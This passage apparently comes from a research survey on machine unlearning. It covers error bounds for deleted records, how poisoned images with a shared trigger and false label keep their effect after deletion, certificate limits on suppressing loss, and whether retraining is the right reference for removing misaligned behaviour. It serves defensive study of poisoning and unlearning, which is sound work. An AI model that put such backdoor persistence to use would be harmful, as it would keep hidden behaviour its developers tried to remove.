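where f_θ is the retrained model's prediction. The three terms on the right are the model's error on the relative, the difference between its predictions for the two records, and the difference between their labels. If they are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, the error on the deleted record can't exceed 0.20.

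This also applies to poisoned data, because the inequality holds whether the labels are right or wrong. If a deleted image and a retained one carry the same trigger and the same false label, a model that fits the retained image and treats the two similarly will still give the deleted image that label.

The harmless examples that remain can also preserve behaviour after the examples that taught it are removed. Li and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss, and a network retrained without them still classified 93.1% of them correctly. A model could similarly infer a dangerous fact from related facts the developer has good reason to keep.

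A record can affect a model even when its deletion floor is low. Polat and colleagues fitted models to a database of 44,344 crystal structures in two ways. The method with the lower errors after retraining also had larger changes in its predictions for more than half of the deleted records. They recommend separately reporting the loss after retraining, the change in the prediction and the accuracy on other data. They also recommend comparing every update with the unedited model, which may already be close to the retrained one.

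### How far suppression can go while matching retraining

Polat and colleagues prove a limit on how much an update can raise the loss on a deleted record and still satisfy a removal certificate. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and *B*, and the certificate has δ = 0. The average loss is the area under a curve that gives the probability of the loss exceeding each value from 0 to *B*. The certificate allows the update to raise each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the average can rise by at most the same factor. Applying this argument to *B* minus the loss gives a second limit. To raise the average loss from Φ to a target τ, the certificate must therefore have

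$$\varepsilon\ge\max\left\{\ln\frac{\tau}{\Phi},\ \ln\frac{B-\Phi}{B-\tau}\right\}$$

Suppose B = 1, retraining gives an average loss of 0.1, and the developer wants a loss of 0.5. The two terms are ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59, so ε must be at least ln 5. At ε = 1, the update could raise the loss to at most 0.27, and if it matched retraining exactly, the loss would be 0.1.

The theorem covers any bounded measurement of a model, so it also limits how far an update can reduce a harmful behaviour. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of answers were misaligned after retraining without the most influential fifth of the data. Reducing this to 5% would require ε to be at least ln 8, about 2.08. A developer therefore can't have both a strict certificate for that forget set and a well-behaved model. Adding more of the bad examples to the forget set would remove the conflict if retraining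 without them made misaligned answers rare enough.

### Is retraining the right reference?

One reply is that retraining is the wrong target when the aim is to remove a behaviour. Goel and colleagues take this view for partly identified poison, and Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction between untraining and unlearning, from the first section, makes the same point more generally. If a company's model helps users build weapons, matching a retrained model that also helps them does not solve the company's problem. Yu and colleagues also showed that when a model is trained in stages, the result of an update that uses only the forget set can depend on the order of the stages, which is another reason to doubt retraining as the target for such updates.

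Another reply is that retraining is still the only reference that isolates what the forget set contributed. A low rate of bad answers doesn't identify its cause, since a model that refuses every question would also have a low rate. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes evidence that a common form of preference training makes the model bypass the components that promote toxic language but leaves most of them in place. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is also unclear how strong the suppression should be, as the averaging example showed.

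Comparing the updated model with one retrained without the forget set is the right way to test whether an update formula works. It also helps a developer find out why an unwanted behaviour remains after an update. If the retrained model still shows the behaviour, a better formula won't help, and the developer needs a larger forget set or a method that targets the behaviour directly. If retraining removes the behaviour, the fault is in the update.

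Whether the model is safe to use is a separate question, which the developer should answer by measuring the behaviour directly. Researchers who plant the poison themselves can also compare the model with one trained without any of it. A developer facing a real attack usually can't make that comparison, and has to test for the behaviour with inputs from outside the forget set.
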